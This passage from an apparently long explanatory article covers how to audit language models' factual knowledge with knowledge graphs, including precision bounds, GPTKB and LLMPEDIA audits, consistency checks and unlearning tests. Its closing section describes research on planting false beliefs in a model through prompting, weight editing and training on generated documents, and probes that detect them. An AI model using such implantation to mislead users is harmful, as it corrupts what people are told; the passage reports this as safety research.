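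Adding more questions doesn't help if a program's accuracy on a fact is correlated with whether the graph records it. Of two equally strong programs, the one whose correct answers are mostly recorded in the graph will usually get the higher MRR. A language model that has learned the best-documented facts may likewise outrank one that has learned just as many facts, but more obscure ones.

To test their theory, Yang and colleagues needed a graph with no missing facts, so they generated family trees with 6,004 entities and 192,532 facts. They hid some of the facts at random and tested 18 versions of four link prediction programs. As predicted, scores on the incomplete data rose more and more slowly as the programs improved, and some programs that scored higher than others on the complete data scored lower than them on the incomplete data.

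Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real graphs may behave differently from family trees. Their derivation also assumes that each question has several correct answers, so it does not apply to birthplaces. They suggest also reporting measures that depend less on the top ranks, such as 1 ÷ log₂(rank + 1). Between ranks 1 and 2, this measure falls from 1 to 0.63, while 1 ÷ rank falls from 1 to 0.5. This reduces the distortion, but the missing answers still count as wrong.

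### A rule for whole sets of triples

Open extraction produces sets of triples instead of answers to questions. In *Start from Zero*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied a similar problem, in which a program has to predict a set of triples missing from a graph without any hint about their subjects, relations or objects. They considered the closed-world assumption too strict for Wikidata, but under the open-world assumption they could not classify any prediction as false.

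Their compromise looks at the pair of entities in a prediction. Suppose a program predicts (*s*, *r*, *o*), and the graph doesn't contain it but has another relation *r*′ between *s* and *o*. The prediction counts as false if *r* and *r*′ are dissimilar, and otherwise remains undecided. The similarity of two relations is

sim(*r*, *r*′) = pairs with both relations ÷ pairs with the rarer relation,

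and they treat relations below 0.8 as dissimilar. "Has father" and "has parent" have a similarity of 1 in a complete graph, because every father is a parent. If the graph records only that someone is a child's parent, the prediction that he is the child's father therefore remains undecided.

This rule can also reject true statements. If the graph records only that someone directed a film, the rule would probably count the claim that she also starred in it as false, even if she did. The verdict on LeCun's US citizenship would depend on an irrelevant fact. The claim would be undecided if the graph had no link between him and the United States, but might be counted as false if the graph recorded that he worked there.

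Zhang and colleagues calculate precision once without the undecided predictions and once counting them as errors, then average the two. Suppose a program predicts 100 triples, of which 40 are in the test data, 10 are false and 50 are undecided. The two precisions are 80% and 40%, so the score is 60%. This score is useful for comparing programs under one fixed rule, but it is not an estimate of what share of the predictions are true.

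### The bounds an auditor can defend

An auditor can avoid guessing by reporting a range. Suppose the reference supports *s* of a model's statements, contradicts *c* and leaves *u* undecided. If *t* of the undecided statements are true, the share of all statements that are true is

(*s* + *t*) / (*s* + *c* + *u*).

Nobody knows *t*, but it can't be less than 0 or more than *u*. The true precision therefore lies between

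*s* / (*s* + *c* + *u*) and (*s* + *u*) / (*s* + *c* + *u*).

The width of the range is the share of undecided statements. For GPT-5.4 in BeQu, the bounds are 67.1% and 95.3%.

The common formula *s* / (*s* + *c*) leaves out undecided statements and gives a value within this range. That value is correct only if undecided statements are true as often as the others. This is doubtful, because undecided statements tend to be about obscure topics, where models probably make more mistakes.

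The bounds are also guaranteed only if every "supported" and "contradicted" verdict is correct. If the judge makes a mistake or the reference contains one, the true precision can fall outside them.

### What the bounds mean for LLMPEDIA

*LLMPEDIA* has models write encyclopedia articles from their weights alone. The procedure resembles the GPTKB crawls and also starts with Vannevar Bush as its first subject, but for each subject the model proposes section headings, writes an article and marks names that could have their own articles. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B wrote about 120,000 each.

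The audit covered a sample of these articles. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, split each article into at most ten separate claims and compared them with evidence. The software searched for this evidence using only the subject's name, so the article's content could not influence what it found. The evidence was either the subject's Wikipedia page or up to three web pages, chosen partly by quality scores for 133 websites. The web search excluded Wikipedia and sites that copy it.

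The judge could call a claim refuted only if the evidence contradicted it. If the evidence gives 1850 as a school's founding year, the claim "founded in 1920" is refuted. If the evidence mentions only the school's location, the claim is "insufficient", the project's term for undecided.

The table shows the results for GPT-5-mini. Distance is the number of links from Vannevar Bush, and the last column applies the formulas above.

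| Subjects | With usable evidence | Supported | Refuted | Undecided | Bounds on precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance 1 | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 94.0–98.0% |
| Distance 2 | 184 of 200 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% | 84.6–99.0% |
| Distance 4 | 134 of 200 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% | 72.6–98.6% |
| Distance 6 | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 56.0–99.0% |
| Random sample, Wikipedia evidence | 567 of 1,000 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% | 68.4–98.9% |
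| Sampled subjects without a Wikipedia page, web evidence | 311 of 433 | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% | 57.6–99.4% |

The project's main result, 68.4% in the random sample, covers only the 567 subjects with a Wikipedia page, although the later *LLMPEDIA* paper about the website describes it as the result for a uniform random sample. Of the other 433 subjects, 122 had no usable web evidence either. If all claims about those 122 count as undecided, the bounds for the full sample are about 57% and 99%. The figure has also changed; a March 2026 abstract of *LLMPEDIA* gave 74.7%.

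The makers conclude that tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which leading models score above 90%, overstate how reliable models are in longer texts. They point out that 68.4% is more than 21 points lower. But 68.4% is only the lower bound, and a precision of 90% or 95% would fit the data equally well. Every MMLU question has a known answer, so MMLU scores have no undecided part.

The audit can't rule out that GPT-5-mini makes more false claims as it moves away from Vannevar Bush. They also argue that it doesn't, since the refuted share stays at 2% or less, but a false claim about an obscure subject is likely to be undecided because the evidence doesn't cover it. If the model invents a subject, there may be no evidence to refute any claim about it. The growing undecided share could therefore consist of obscure knowledge, invention or both, as the website paper's abstract acknowledges.

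Missing entries also weaken comparisons between models. On a sample of subjects that all three models wrote about, Wikipedia supported 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims and 79.1% of Llama's. Llama's upper bound is about 96%, so the ranges overlap. GPT-5-mini is probably more accurate, because the subjects and the evidence were the same, but Llama may also have included more details that Wikipedia leaves out.

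A person checked 99 of the judge's Wikipedia-based verdicts, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 88% of the "supported", 82% of the "refuted" and 94% of the "insufficient" verdicts. However, the published figures are inconsistent, because 82% agreement means that the person confirmed 27 "refuted" verdicts, but the person labelled only 24 claims as refuted.

The makers argue that the judge's errors largely cancel out, because the person and the judge labelled similar numbers of claims as supported. But the sample had equal numbers of each verdict, while in the audit "supported" was more than twice as common as "insufficient". If 12% of the audit's "supported" verdicts are wrong, correcting them would lower the 68.4% lower bound by about 8 points, and correcting the other verdicts would add back only about 2, leaving about 62%. This estimate is rough because the sample had only 33 verdicts of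 each kind.

### Ways to settle more statements

A **completeness statement** records that a graph lists every object for a given subject and relation. An auditor can then apply the closed-world assumption to that list alone. *Completeness-aware Rule Learning from Knowledge Graphs* (Pellissier Tanon, Stepanova and colleagues, 2018) proposed using such information to assess rules like those from AMIE, because gaps in a graph can otherwise lead to false conclusions, such as that all artists have won an award.

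Even knowing only the number of correct answers can help. If a reliable source lists three children for Einstein and the graph includes one, at most two other names can be right. If a model gives five other names, at least three are wrong, although the auditor can't tell which. Someone has to verify each list or number and update it when, for example, a new person wins an award. Everything outside the verified lists remains undecided.

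Explicit negative statements remove the ambiguity of a missing entry in individual cases. For example, Wikidata's "no value" entry for Alan Turing's spouse rules out every possible name at once. But recording every false statement separately would be impossible. Nickel and colleagues calculate that Freebase's 40 million entities and 35,000 relations could form more than 10¹⁹ triples, of which only a tiny fraction are likely to be true.

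Software can derive some negative statements from general constraints, such as that people marry only other people and are less than three metres tall. This takes little effort, but it mainly catches absurd claims and would miss, for example, a model naming the wrong person as someone's spouse.

Web evidence is the cheapest way to check many statements. The whole LLMPEDIA project, including writing the articles, spent about $3,500 on commercial models. In GPT-5-mini's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and left six undecided. Web pages supported five of those six, which narrows the bounds on the article's accuracy from 40–100% to 90–100%.

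That article is about a well-documented event. Web evidence was much less decisive for subjects without a Wikipedia page, where 41.8% of claims remained undecided even when the search found usable pages. This is partly because LLMPEDIA strictly limits which websites it uses. A wider search would settle more claims, but with less reliable sources.

**Human labelling** costs more per statement, but an auditor needs only a random sample of the undecided statements. If people investigate 100 of LLMPEDIA's undecided claims from the 567 subjects and find 70 true, 20 false and 10 impossible to settle, the estimated share of true claims among the undecided is between 70% and 80%. The new bounds on precision are 68.4% + 0.7 × 30.5% = 89.8% and 68.4% + 0.8 × 30.5% = 92.8%, with a sampling error of about 3 points either way. Including that error, the 100 checks would narrow the range from 30 points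 to about 9.

People who recheck the undecided claims need sources the judge didn't use, or they will mostly confirm that the claims are undecided. They should also check whether each subject exists. If they find no record of it where one should exist, all the claims about it are probably made up. A judge that never treats a missing entry as refutation would have left those claims undecided.

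## How much of a model's knowledge an audit reaches

Even if people settled every undecided statement in an audit, the score would describe only those statements. An audit can miss:

- facts that the model holds but does not state;
- facts that it states about things the graph does not contain;
- beliefs that a triple expresses badly.

An auditor can find facts the model hasn't stated by asking it more questions, and can use other sources to check statements that the graph doesn't cover. Neither method helps with a belief that doesn't fit into a triple.

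### Facts the model does not state

Nobody can calculate what share of a model's knowledge an audit reaches, because nobody has a complete list of what the model knows. BeQu, the benchmark by Giordano and Razniewski, measures only what models state, so low recall there doesn't show that a model lacked the missing facts. Gekhman and colleagues have more direct evidence of unstated knowledge, from small models. On 56% of their questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Their probe could have raised accuracy by a further 40%, in relative terms, if the samples had included every correct answer that it ranked first.

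Repeated crawls allow a rough estimate of what one crawl misses. Ecologists count the fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the two catches contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ fish and have *m* in common, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Each crawl on ancient Babylon found about 1,670 entities, and two crawls typically shared about 830. Based on this overlap, the procedure could find an estimated 3,360 entities in total, and one crawl reaches roughly half of them. Counting near-identical names as matches lowers the estimated total to about 2,900.

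This method assumes that every entity is equally easy to find, but some were harder to find than others. Giordano and Razniewski measured a similarity between crawls of 0.22 for entities absent from Wikidata and 0.51 for the quarter of entities with the most Wikidata statements. The true total is therefore probably higher than the estimate, although it would include names that the model invented. A single crawl is also most likely to miss the entities that an auditor can't look up in Wikidata.

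How much an audit reaches also depends on the language of the prompt. Among the Babylon crawls that ended, the Turkish one found 412 entities and the Russian one 6,016. After translation into English, crawls in different languages shared an average of 28% of their entities, counting near matches, compared with 58% for repeated English crawls. Part of the difference comes from inconsistent translation of names, but an English-only audit probably misses some of what a model would state in other languages.

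### Entities that Wikidata lacks

Hu and colleagues drew 1,000 entities at random from GPTKB 2.0, the collection of statements from GPT-5.1, and found that 36.8% were not in Wikidata, which would be about 590,000 entities in the whole collection. They searched the web for the 368 missing entities and verified that 90.5% existed, judged 4.9% plausible and found no evidence for 4.6%. In a separate sample of 200 entities from the whole collection, they verified 96% and found no evidence for 2%. One entity they couldn't verify was "God and Fatherland", which GPT-5.1 had described as the official English motto of the Colombian Air Force.

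Most of the entities missing from Wikidata are therefore real, though the model may still have stated false things about them. The missing entities are also more obscure than average, with 62.5% occurring only once in the collection, compared with 55.6% of all entities. An auditor who relied on Wikidata alone would miss over a third of the entities, but probably a smaller share of the triples.

In GPTKB v1.5, the earlier collection from GPT-4.1, the share of entities in Wikidata fell as the crawl moved further from its starting entity, Vannevar Bush. Ghosh and colleagues sampled 100 entities from each layer of the crawl, and on average 43% were in Wikidata. This average gives small early layers the same weight as large later ones, so it is not comparable with the 63.2% for GPTKB 2.0.

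### The audit of GPTKB v1.5

Ghosh and colleagues also sampled 100 triples per layer. For each triple, software searched the web for the subject and object, and Llama 3.1 70B judged the triple from the top five results. It labelled 75% of the triples true and another 5.5% plausible, which leaves 19.5% false. The results by domain were:

| Subject matter | Judged false | Judged plausible | Judged true |
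|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 17.5% | 6.8% | 75.7% |
| Persons | 19.3% | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Organizations | 20.0% | 7.8% | 72.2% |
| Business | 23.0% | 8.1% | 68.9% |
| Science | 23.8% | 5.6% | 70.6% |
| Sports | 24.1% | 8.4% | 67.5% |
| Politics | 27.3% | 0% | 72.7% |

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that business and sports had the fewest true statements because facts in those domains are more often numerical and change quickly. But the differences are small, and the politics figures may be based on only 11 triples.

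Accuracy stayed about the same from layer to layer, even as fewer of the entities were in Wikidata. An entity's absence from Wikidata is therefore weak evidence that the model is wrong about it. But each layer's accuracy has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the audit could have missed a small decline.

The 75% figure probably understates GPT-4.1's accuracy. A similar judge, Llama 4 Scout, labelled only 79.9% of GPT-5.1's triples true, but a person who checked 200 of them for Hu and colleagues, with a description of each subject, labelled 94.5% true. Much of the gap between GPT-4.1's 75% and GPT-5.1's 94.5% may therefore come from using software to check one model's triples and a person to check the other's.

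The 75% and GPT-4.1's score of 90.2% on MMLU measure different things, though Ghosh and colleagues contrast them and conclude that the model is less accurate than such tests suggest. MMLU's questions cover academic subjects and offer four answers, so guessing alone would score 25%, and some questions test reasoning more than recall. In the crawl, GPT-4.1 had no answers to choose from, but it could leave out anything it was unsure of. The crawl also covered villages and minor albums that no exam would include. A fairer comparison would test the model on four-option questions made from a sample of the crawl's subjects and relations.

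Americans account for 31.5% of the nationality statements in GPTKB v1.5 but 4.3% of the world's population. The British account for 12.4% of the statements and 0.8% of the population, Indians for 3.6% and 18.2%, and the Chinese for about 1% and 17.6%. World population is only a rough comparison, because the collection covers notable people, many of them dead. The English prompts may also have contributed to the skew. Hu and colleagues found a similar skew in GPTKB 2.0, counting 86,000 entries for the United States and 1,000 for China.

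GPTKB v1.5 describes 196,000 subjects as female and 168,000 as male, a ratio of 1.16, whereas Wikidata has about one woman for every five men. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a sign that OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 to counteract gender bias. The evidence is weak, because GPTKB v1.5 gives a gender for only about 22% of people. Among politicians with a stated gender, there are about three women for every man, but GPT-4.1 may mention gender more often when a politician is a woman, as many texts do. Some traditional patterns remain, with a female-to-male ratio of 39.5 for nurses and 0.38 for software engineers. In GPTKB 2.0, men outnumber women by 70,000 to 34,000. The cause of this reversal is unclear, because the model, the prompt and the software had all changed.

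About 2.7 million triples in GPTKB v1.5 have a date that software could read. The number per year peaks at 2020 and drops sharply around June 2024, the training cutoff that OpenAI reports for GPT-4.1. An auditor could use these counts to estimate the cutoff of a model whose developer doesn't disclose it. For GPT-4.1, the monthly count of deaths in 2024 gives a much closer estimate than the peak year, which is four years before the cutoff. The dates also give clues about the model's sources. They spike at 1753 and 1758, the years in which Carl Linnaeus published the works that founded the modern naming of plants and animals, and over 80% of the triples with these dates record when someone first described a species.

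### Checks that need no matching entry

An auditor can find some errors without looking anything up, by testing whether a model's statements are compatible with each other. Common rules include:

- **Symmetry:** if A is married to B, then B is married to A.
- **Type:** a place of birth must be a place.
- **Single value:** a person has only one date of birth.
- **Transitivity:** if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C.

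When two statements break a sound rule, at least one of them is wrong, though the rule doesn't show which.

*Knowledge-based Consistency Testing of Large Language Models* (Rajan, Soremekun and Chattopadhyay, 2024) presents KONTEST, a system that runs such checks automatically. It takes a chain of places from Wikidata, such as Kinawley, Ulster and Ireland. For each pair of places, it writes two yes-or-no questions with the same meaning, then asks them in separate conversations and also one after the other in the same conversation. It checks whether the answers agree and whether the "yes" answers are consistent with transitivity. GPT-3.5 accepted that Kinawley is in Ulster and that Ulster is in Ireland, but denied that Kinawley is in Ireland.

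KONTEST counts this as an inconsistency, but the transitivity rule is doubtful here. Ulster lies on both sides of the Irish border, and the village of Kinawley is on the northern side, so it is on the island of Ireland but not in the Republic. Transitivity holds only if each place lies wholly inside the next and every name keeps the same meaning.

The tests covered places and music, and used four models from 2023: GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Llama 2 7B and Falcon 7B. Of 9,979 valid tests, 19.2% revealed an inconsistency. The rate was 21.0% for questions with the same meaning and 8.9% for transitivity. These models are long out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

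Rajan and colleagues also measured a "knowledge gap", the share of Wikidata facts that a model did not confirm in either of two wordings. The gap averaged 16.5%, but would have been 26.0% or 33.0% with only one wording, depending on which. Falcon had the smallest gap for places, 3.1%, but Rajan and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to answer "yes" to everything. The correct answer was always "yes" because they tested only facts in Wikidata, which is too incomplete for them to be sure that a statement missing from it is false. A coverage score from such a test means little unless the auditor also includes statements known to be false.

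Software can also apply rules to a finished collection, such as the rule that if A is listed as B's spouse, B should be listed as A's. In GPTKB v1.5, only 16% of spouse statements had this counterpart. Sibling statements were the most complete of the 20 common symmetric relations that Ghosh and colleagues examined, at 23%. A missing counterpart doesn't contradict the original statement. The crawl may have stopped before it reached the spouse, or the two entries may use different names for the same person. But missing entries don't fully explain the gap, since GPT-4.1 usually failed to give the expected spouse when Ghosh and colleagues asked it directly.

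Type checks found over 4,000 family relationships between a fictional character and a real person. For example, the collection correctly lists the character Alexander Hamilton in the musical *Hamilton* as married to Eliza Hamilton, but confuses her with the historical person of the same name. The relation "children" sometimes has a name as its object and sometimes a number, which breaks a type rule even though neither statement is false.

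The main limitation is that a false belief can be consistent. For example, GPT-5.4 wrongly placed the Conner House in Norman, Cleveland County, Oklahoma. The answer satisfies every rule because Norman is a city in that county, the county is in Oklahoma, and the house has only one location.

### How large a sample has to be

The person who checked 200 triples from GPTKB 2.0 labelled 189 of them, or 94.5%, true. Another random sample would have given a slightly different result. A standard formula for the range of plausible values, the Wilson interval, is

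(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed share, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it gives 90.4% to 96.9%. This range doesn't allow for mistakes in the labels. A second person checked 100 of the same triples and labelled only 90% true.

Four of the 200 triples were labelled false. The same formula gives a range of 0.8% to 5.0% for the share of false triples in the whole collection, or about 300,000 to 1.9 million triples. A sample of this size is useful for estimating the overall error rate, but it is very unlikely to include any particular false triple.

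Suppose that 50 of the 38.4 million triples repeat a dangerous false claim. A random draw has a 1 in 768,000 chance of finding one of them, so the chance that *n* draws all miss is

(1 − 1/768,000)*ⁿ*.

An auditor needs about 2.3 million draws to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the target triples, or 2.2 million if no triple is drawn twice. At one minute per triple, checking 2.3 million would take one person about 19 years of full-time work. With 200 draws, the chance is about 1 in 3,800.

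After finding the triples, the auditor would still have to recognize that they matter more than ordinary errors. The sample of 2.3 million would contain about three of the 50, along with about 46,000 ordinary errors if 2% of all triples are false.

The task is much easier if the auditor can guess the topic. If all 50 triples are among 10,000 about one medicine, a random sample of about 580 of those 10,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 50. A sample from the wrong topic will include none of them. Some topics are small enough to check completely. Giordano and Razniewski's crawls about the DAX 40 stock index produced an average of only 1,656 triples.

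An auditor can also search specifically for risky content. Ghosh and colleagues searched the relation names in GPTKB v1.5 for eight kinds of sensitive information, including contact details, finances and military matters. They found phone numbers for two subjects and an email address for one. A random sample of a thousand triples would almost certainly have missed them. Their search could still have missed a phone number stored under a relation with an unexpected name.

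Other tests adjust the sample to cover more varied subjects. *KGHaluBench* draws entities at random from Wikidata but gives priority to less common types, such as paintings, so that people don't dominate the test. It also discards entities with fewer than three suitable facts, which removes some of the most obscure ones. Results from this kind of sample, or from one chosen by risk, don't give the model's overall accuracy unless the auditor weights them to undo the selection. The simplest approach is to draw one random sample to estimate the error rate and a separate targeted sample to look for serious errors.

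Another approach is to test every fact in a graph. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs*, did this with more than 10 million facts from DBpedia. Asking a model about all of them would have been too expensive, so they used a shortcut:

1. They turned some of the triples into statements and made false versions by replacing one part at random.
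2. They asked the model whether each statement was true, allowing "I don't know".
3. They trained a small classifier to predict these answers from the model's activations.
4. They used the classifier to predict the answers for the rest of the graph.

This covers far more facts than a sample, but most of the answers are the classifier's predictions. If the classifier were wrong 1% of the time, it would make 100,000 mistakes on 10 million facts, far too many for an auditor looking for 50 false beliefs. Liu and colleagues also found that activations from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 worked about as well as those from the 70-billion-parameter version. Using the smaller model saves computing power, but the finding suggests that the classifier may partly detect which statements are easy for any Llama 2 model. If so, it could miss a false belief that only the larger model holds.

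### Beliefs that triples express badly

Checking every triple would still miss beliefs that depend on how several facts fit together. Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. Simple triples list the two prizes and the two years separately, so a model that swapped the years would produce the same four triples and get a perfect score. Wikidata's qualifiers prevent this by attaching each year to its prize, unless the auditor removes them. A relation name can also hold the extra detail, as in GPT-5.1's "distanceToDresden", but few graphs contain such relations.

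Conditional claims lose their conditions when they are reduced to triples. The triple (penicillin, treats, strep throat) is correct, but it omits that penicillin can be dangerous for patients who are allergic to it. One model might have learned this exception and another might have learned that penicillin is safe for everyone, but both would output the same triple, and the reference would support it.

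A triple that states a causal claim omits the size of the effect and what would have happened without the cause, which are often what people disagree about. For example, (smoking, causes, lung cancer) fits the belief that smoking greatly raises the risk of lung cancer, but it also fits the false belief that every smoker gets the disease.

Disputed claims can make a well-informed model look inconsistent. Several Greek cities claim to be Homer's birthplace. A model that lists two of them breaks the single-value rule, while one that states a single city as fact passes. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on obscure facts for which sources give different accounts. The models often recalled only some of the accounts and favoured the dominant one. Larger models and more reasoning helped but did not solve the problem. Recall was more complete when the less common account appeared more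 often in the text the study analysed. If a graph contains only the dominant account, an audit will count the model's incomplete answer as correct.

Some triples express a judgment more than a fact. GPTKB v1.5 has 977,561 triples with the relation "notable for", and what makes a person notable is partly a matter of opinion. A search can confirm that a person did something, but not that they are notable for it.

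Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that audited GPTKB v1.5, point out that research on consistency concentrates on simple rewordings and neglects complex queries. Rajan and colleagues acknowledge that their consistency test, KONTEST, may be hard to adapt to information that a knowledge graph can't hold.

When a claim depends on a date or an exception, an auditor can write out the full sentence, change one part at a time and ask the model whether each version is true. For Curie's prizes, one version would swap the years. For penicillin, one would leave out the exception for allergies and another would extend that exception to every patient. A model that accepts all the versions hasn't shown that it knows the date or exception. The auditor would usually need a document or an expert to decide which versions are correct, since the graph contains only the simple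 triple.

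## What an overseer can learn

The people who oversee an AI system may work for its developer, a regulator or an outside auditor. A graph audit is a good way for them to find ordinary errors about public facts, but it is much less suited to finding lies.

### The case for a readable copy

*Epistemic Twins* (2026), a position paper, argues for building large, human-readable approximations of what language models believe. People mostly study a model by testing it on tasks chosen in advance or by tracing its outputs to particular weights. Both methods find only what a researcher already thought to look for. With a readable approximation, an auditor could collect the model's statements first and decide what to ask afterwards.

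The GPTKB collections show that checking a model's factual beliefs is partly feasible. Ghosh and colleagues searched an existing collection of GPT-4.1's statements for phone numbers, so they needed no new prompts. The collection's makers had used OpenAI's paid service, so an outsider with a few thousand dollars could build a similar one without access to the weights. A collection also remains available after the developer retires the model.

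However, nobody can read 38 million triples, so people have to search them, and a search again depends on what someone thinks to look for. The advantage is that an auditor can run a new search whenever a new concern comes up.

*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that language models can't reach superhuman intelligence without organizing their knowledge into explicit propositions with consistent probabilities. It accepts that a model with coherent probabilities across paraphrases, translations and implications would refute this. Smolin and Wilder provide some evidence on wording, though they didn't test translation. They fitted their formula to two ways of framing a decision, such as bets and probability thresholds, and it still predicted the best models' choices well when the decision was framed a third way. The case for a readable copy doesn't depend on the stronger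 claim, because overseers need to inspect a model's beliefs however the model stores them.

### Ordinary errors

An audit can show an overseer which public subjects a model gets wrong most often, and which of its errors newer training data would probably fix. The overseer still has to investigate the contradictions between the model and the graph, since many come from errors in the matching, the judge or the graph rather than in the model.

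Comparing two versions of a model on the same facts can cancel out some of the effect of errors in the graph. Suppose the old version contradicts the graph on 60 of 1,000 facts and the new one on 45, and that in 20 of these cases, the same 20 for both versions, the graph is wrong and the model is right. The true error counts are 40 and 25, so both raw counts are too high, but the difference of 15 is correct.

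Comparing two versions of a model against the same knowledge graph fails if the new version has learned facts that are not yet in the graph. A model that changes its answer for Roku's headquarters from Los Gatos to San Jose has improved, but it will score worse against a graph that still lists Los Gatos. The auditor should therefore check the facts on which the verdict changed, which are usually few enough to check by hand.

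### Whether a deletion worked

Developers sometimes have to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous information from a model. Training a new model without it is expensive, so they adjust the existing weights, which is called **unlearning**. Asking the model for the deleted fact is an incomplete check, because the model may still hold other facts that imply it. For example, a model that no longer affirms that Mount Fuji is a volcano may still affirm that the mountain has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters.

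Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, used a knowledge graph to look for such facts in two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B:

1. For each model, they chose 200 facts that it already held with confidence. The facts came from YAGO3-10, an edition of YAGO with over a million triples.
2. They used an unlearning method to remove those facts.
3. Starting from the subject of each deleted fact, they asked the altered model whether related triples were true, with the options "yes", "no" and "unknown". They kept triples that the model affirmed with enough confidence, then continued from the objects of those triples, for up to three steps.
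4. A judge model, OpenAI's o4-mini, rated from 0 to 5 how strongly the kept triples implied the deleted fact. Its instructions were to use nothing else.
5. The deletion score was the average of (rating before − rating after) ÷ rating before. A score of 1 means that the judge could no longer infer any of the facts, and 0 means no change.

They measured confidence by entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

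where the sum covers the probabilities of the three options. *H* is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it is evenly split between two options. Wei and colleagues kept a triple if *H* was at most 1. They first corrected the probabilities with temperature scaling, because asking the models for a numerical confidence gave inaccurate results.

For comparison, they also calculated a score from the deleted triple alone. They tested five unlearning methods in 40 combinations of model, method and training format, five of which appear in the table. NPO trains a model to make the unwanted answer less likely than it was originally, while SCRUB trains it to differ from the original model on the deleted facts and match it elsewhere. The last column shows the share of answers that stayed the same when the model was asked about 2,000 neighbouring facts.

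| Model and method | Score, deleted fact only | Score, with related facts | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SCRUB, all weights, trained on questions | 0.959 | 0.658 | 14.5% |
| Llama, NPO, few added weights, trained on questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 93.6% |
| Llama, SCRUB, few added weights, trained on sentences | 0.211 | 0.033 | 99.7% |
| Qwen, SCRUB, all weights, trained on questions | 0.963 | 0.941 | 60.7% |
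| Qwen, NPO, few added weights, trained on sentences | 0.389 | 0.244 | 94.3% |

In most combinations, the score fell by at least 20% when the judge was given the related facts. The highest scores came with heavy damage to neighbouring knowledge. No method consistently removed the target facts while leaving the rest intact.

One deleted fact was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, an office complex in Toronto. The model's entropy on it rose from 0.252 to 1.127, so it counted as forgotten. But the model's answers still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The entropies on these statements were 0.512 and 0.441, or about 90% confidence in each if the rest of the probability was on one other option. The judge inferred the deleted fact from these two statements.

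The inference that the architect designed the building is only a plausible guess, because an architect known for working with a property company didn't necessarily design a particular building it owns. Wei and colleagues also didn't ask the altered model to make this inference. Their results show that clues to the fact remain in the model, but not that the model still knows the fact.

The judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on 50 facts, though the judge sometimes missed inferences with several steps. A stricter confidence threshold excludes more of the related facts, which makes the deletion look more successful.

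An overseer has to decide what deleting a fact from a model is meant to achieve. If the fact follows from other public facts, preventing the model from inferring it may require deleting those facts too. That would be excessive for most copyrighted text, but may be justified for instructions for making a weapon.

A graph also makes it easy to reverse a question about a deleted fact. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) trained models to forget Wikidata facts using only direct questions, then tested them with rewordings, reversed questions and questions that combine several facts. On Llama-3-8B, their own method had a perfect forgetting score on everything except reversed questions, where it scored 0.725. NPO scored 0.635 on direct questions and 0.209 on reversed ones. Testing with direct questions alone would have overstated how well both methods made the model forget.

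An auditor can also build the graph from the text that a model is supposed to forget. *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning via Knowledge Graph Traversal* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) did this for a test that had only 100 questions about a large collection of news. Software extracted 24,763 facts from the text, removed those that also appeared in text the model was allowed to remember, and wrote 69,609 questions about the remaining 16,912.

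Jiang and colleagues emphasize that their long test found over 1,200 times as many remembered answers in the original model as the short test did (23,605 against 19). Most of that difference arises because the long test asks roughly 700 times as many questions. The effect of unlearning is more informative than this ratio. One unlearning method cut remembered answers by 84% on the short test (from 19 to 3) but by only 8% on the long one (from 23,605 to 21,650). An overseer who saw only the short test's results would have thought the deletion had mostly worked.

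### Planted falsehoods

Someone could also train a model to hold a false belief. An attacker might do this to mislead users, and safety researchers study it because control over a model's beliefs might help to keep it safe. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply such beliefs take hold, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. For each falsehood they wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. They then tried three ways of implanting it:

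- **Prompting:** Claude wrote 20 persuasive instructions to place before the conversation, and they used the most effective one.
- **Direct editing:** A method called AlphaEdit changed the weights associated with each claim in the description.
- **Document training:** A language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents consistent with the falsehood. They trained the model on these along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

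The researchers measured the depth of a belief in three ways. First, they tested whether the model applied the belief elsewhere. A model that believes cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven and account for it when it estimates a bakery's maintenance costs. Second, they tested whether the belief survived pressure. They told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text containing the falsehood, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Third, they checked whether truth probes, which read a model's activations, classified the falsehood as true.

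Direct editing did poorly on all three tests. Prompted models used the falsehood in other tasks but often abandoned it under pressure. Models trained on documents usually passed all three tests, except with the most absurd claims. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, reasoning for longer made almost no difference. The model mentioned that 350°F was the common advice and still chose 450°F.

Slocum and colleagues then trained new probes specifically to separate planted falsehoods from true statements. This experiment used a smaller Llama model.

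| Kind of falsehood | Example | Beliefs from document training | Could the new probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held up well | No |
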